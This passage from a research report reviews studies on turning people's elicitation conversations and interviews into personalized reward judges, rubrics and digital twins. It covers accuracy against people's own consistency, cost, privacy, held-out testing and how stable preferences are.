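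It is less clear that reflection caused the improvement. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), the comparison model received only what people had said before the reflection step. If so, it also lacked the explanations from the uncertainty loop, which could account for some of the difference. Participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, and seven of the 21 had chosen to explain the examples again after the system's suggestions. For anyone who had changed their mind, the comparison model had to predict the new view from earlier statements. The model given the full conversation may have predicted better partly because the system had helped to form the views being predicted.

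Using the transcript didn't always work better than using ordinary labels. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels scored 59% to the system's 68% in the first study, but 79% to the system's 65% in the second. The second task was probably easier to learn from labels because the network received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers, and eight of the nine people cared about minimising casualties and about who was obeying traffic rules.

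Blair and colleagues point out that their system needed only a handful of examples per person, but it took people longer than labelling would have. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed people labelled, 30 labels would have taken about eight and seven minutes respectively. In the second study, the labels also gave better predictions than the dialogue.

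The system ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably make better use of the same conversations. The studies measured only how well the system predicted labels. The researchers didn't train an agent with it or test it on text responses like the comments Ana wants.

### Simulations built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, used much longer transcripts. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The researchers put each full transcript into a language model's prompt and told it to answer as that person. They then compared the model's responses with the person's own survey answers and behaviour in experiments.

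People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers gave everyone the same questions again two weeks later and calculated

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's accuracy in repeating their own answers

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the model matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people gave the same answer again 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 0.85. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds.

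Those results came from GPT-4o and are now mainly of historical interest. Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 in a 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The table shows how often the model gave the same answer as the person. The results for shortened interviews come from exploratory analyses.

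| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A few demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The interview with 80% removed at random | 67.1% |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
| The full interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| (The person, two weeks later) | 79.5% |

The full interview closed a little under half of the gap between accuracy with the demographic facts and people's own consistency. The summary kept 8.3 of the 9 points that the full interview added, so a transcript can be shortened without losing much accuracy. The self-written paragraph, a short self-description for a stranger, added nothing, while the summary covered whatever the interview had covered. With the full interview, Opus 5.5 was almost exactly as accurate as the far less capable GPT-4o, though on a slightly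 different set of questions. Accuracy may therefore be limited more by what the interviews contain than by how well the model reads them.

Interviews didn't help to predict how people played economic games for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview, 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.28 when guessing that everyone would make the average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 after two weeks. So what people say about themselves may be a better guide to their opinions than to their behaviour. After collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

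Other researchers have reported similar accuracy for digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person, which reached 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the consistency of people's own answers. It cautions that such scores don't show how much research on real people a twin could replace. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that adding interview transcripts to demographic facts generally improved predictions of how people would respond to marketing material. AI-moderated interviews had no measurable advantage over interviews with fixed questions.

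### When the judge makes too much of what it knows

A judge that knows a lot about someone may use that knowledge where the person would rather it didn't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to facts about the person and one without. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%. When the instructions told it to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

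A model judge with the same personal facts chose personalised answers much more often than people did. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, it matched 59.6% of their choices. A rubric of about a dozen features, with weights learned from other participants' choices, matched 72.8%. Three of the features concerned the use of personal information, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user.

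The judge had a short list of stored facts rather than a conversation about what the person wanted, so a transcript might mislead it less. But a judge given the transcript could still reward a comment that begins "Since harsh feedback makes you stop writing, I'll be gentle", which Ana might find worse than harsh feedback.

### What it costs to keep everything

The judge has to process the whole transcript for every score. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) reports that a simulated survey of about 30 questions cost 0.5 to 1.1 cents, depending on the model. Its inputs were about 40,500 tokens, which is longer than most transcripts would be. The small training run described at the start of this report would need 61,440 scores if each round had eight responses. At those prices, they would cost roughly $300 to $660 for one person and at least $295,000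 for a thousand people. Many providers charge less for repeated input, so the cost could be lower.

Blair and colleagues suggest having the language model write a short program that calculates the reward, which takes less compute but is less flexible. A developer could also use the transcript to label many pairs and fit an ordinary reward model to them. Both options again reduce the transcript to something simpler, so the developer has to test what was lost.

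Privacy is harder to protect with a transcript than with a rubric. A criterion such as "corrects the wrong year" reveals almost nothing about Ana, but her remark that harshness makes her stop writing is personal. Park and colleagues worked with their ethics board for more than six months on consent. They replaced names with pseudonyms, warned people that complete anonymity was hard to achieve, and promised to honour data-removal requests for 25 years. Deleting a transcript stops a judge from using it but doesn't undo the training of a model that learned from the judge's scores.

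An auditor can't tell from reading a transcript which sentence produced a score. One way to find out is to delete a sentence and score the same responses again. If removing "Go gently when the piece is personal" doesn't change the scores of comments on memoirs, the judge wasn't using it.

Developers can score a response separately with each person's transcript and then combine the scores, since the transcripts themselves can't be averaged. Blair and colleagues see an advantage in this, because developers have to choose openly how to combine the scores, for example by maximising the average or the score of the least satisfied person. Each person added means scoring every response one more time.

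### Testing with held-out judgements

The most direct test of a transcript, a rubric, a rule or a reward model is how well it predicts the person's held-out judgements. Each participant in the respect study made only 20 held-out judgements, so an accuracy of 68% measured for one participant has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The study therefore supports a claim about the average participant but not about individuals.

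A developer choosing between two versions can learn more from each case by asking only about cases where the versions disagree. Suppose a rubric and a set of rules for Ana choose differently on 80 of 1,000 pairs of comments. A random sample of 20 pairs would include fewer than two of those 80 on average. If Ana instead judges 20 of the 80, and the rubric is right about 15, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. This shows which version is better but not how accurate either is overall, since the versions agree on most pairs.

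The test also needs a control, because a judge can often predict people's choices without any information about them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared digital twins with the people they represented on the same questions across a wide range of studies. Park and colleagues reproduced one of its findings. When a model was given only demographic facts, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time. When it was given interviews and survey answers, its match with the person rose to 73% and its match with the uninformed model fell to 64%. For Ana, a developer could run the judge on the test cases with her transcript, with no transcript and with someone else's. Only a better score with her transcript than in both other conditions would show that the judge had learned something specific to her.

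### How consistent is the person?

Even a perfect record of someone's preferences can't predict every choice if the person answers differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences, which makes the test less noisy but leaves out close calls.

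It is tempting to treat 68% as the highest accuracy a model could reach, but the true limit can be higher. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability q each time, independently of what they said before. They agree with themselves with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.8, a is 0.68. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 80% of the time, because it doesn't waver and only the person's second answer can go wrong. If q varies between cases, the best possible accuracy lies somewhere between a and

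½ · (1 + √(2a − 1))

which here means between 68% and 80%. It is at the bottom of the range if people are certain about some cases and toss a coin on the rest. For the strong preferences, the range is about 74% to 85%, so the rubric's 72.8% may or may not be close to the limit. The 73.9% is also uncertain by about 13 points either way, because it comes from only 46 comparisons.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. That limit is reasonable when the goal is a shared standard, but wrong for a model of one person. If Ana disagrees with other writers but is consistent herself, her reduction should preserve the disagreement.

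In the largest of these consistency studies, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when several considerations conflicted. Predictive models made more errors for people whose answers and apparent methods of deciding were unstable, and those errors increased over time.

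Some of these changes looked like noise, but others came from people who began to rely on fewer considerations. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither. The pattern of answers can help decide. Someone who picks both A and B within the same session is probably undecided. If they pick A throughout the first two sessions and B from then on, they have probably changed their mind, and averaging all their answers would give a preference they never held.

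People can also change their minds during the conversation. In interviews about the same kidney decisions, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) found that some participants reversed their view of whether a feature mattered while explaining that view. A full transcript then contains both views, and a judge has to recognise that the later one replaced the earlier one.

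### Asking the person to check it

The developer can show Ana her rubric or rules and ask her to correct them. She would probably notice if a rule required gentle comments on everything, but her approval wouldn't prove much. In Wu's experiment with swapped responses, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps they saw.

A person's approval is stronger evidence that a rubric is correct if they notice mistakes more often. Suppose a rubric has a 30% chance of containing an error, and Ana never objects to a correct rubric. If she notices half of all errors, her approval lowers that chance to about 18%. If she notices only 9% of them, the rate in Wu's experiment, her approval lowers it only to about 28%. A developer can estimate how often she notices errors by showing her a few versions with deliberate mistakes, such as a missing condition, and telling her about them afterwards.

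Specific questions make it harder for people to approve a system's guess without thinking. Blair and colleagues built a system that states its guess about a person's criteria and asks whether particular alternatives matter too. But some participants changed their idea of respect in response, so a correction can express a new preference as well as fix the description of an old one.

*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) automates the check. Its method writes criteria from samples of a person's history, tests each criterion against all the samples and discards the criteria that don't hold consistently. This should remove accidental patterns, but it could also remove Ana's condition. "Is blunt" would fail on her memoirs and "is gentle" would fail on her arguments, so only a criterion that included the condition would survive. Because the method tests the criteria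 on the same samples it used to write them, passing is weaker evidence than predicting held-out judgements.

### Cases the conversation never touched

Testing on cases the person discussed shows whether the reduction kept what they said, but not whether it generalises. Park and colleagues found that the interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring answers to about another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on its general knowledge of people.

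A developer can sort Ana's test cases in the same way. Ana says in her transcript that she wants blunt comments on arguments. The transcript gives some basis for guessing that she would want gentle comments on a travel diary, but none for guessing whether she likes bullet points. An overall average can hide large differences between these groups. Suppose a judge's accuracy is 95% on the 10 cases that the transcript settles, 75% on the 40 it bears on without settling, and 60% on the other 50. Its overall accuracy is 69.5%. If a reduction lost everything Ana said outright, and accuracy on the first 10 cases fell to 60%, overall accuracy would still be 66%. The small difference between full interviews and summaries in Park and colleagues' results could hide similar losses.

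A high score on cases that the transcript gives no evidence about may just mean that Ana's tastes are typical. It would be more informative to check whether the judge scores higher with the transcript than without it, and whether it answers "can't decide".

### Comparing reductions of the same conversations

No published study seems to turn the same elicitation conversations into comparison pairs, ratings, rubrics and rules, and then test them all on the same people's held-out judgements. Park and colleagues come closest by comparing full interviews with summaries and shortened versions, but they tested these on survey answers rather than choices between responses. CLIPR's rules did better than GATE's raw transcripts for most household tasks, but the rules and transcripts came from different conversations.

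A fair comparison would give every version the same transcripts and the same judge, and would limit the extra time each person could spend on labels or corrections. Otherwise, a version could win because its makers had asked more questions. The test would also need enough cases where a condition applies, where two wishes conflict and where the person is unsure, because a random sample might contain very few of them. Participants would judge part of the test again some weeks later, so that researchers could tell apart what each reduction had lost and what people had changed their minds about.
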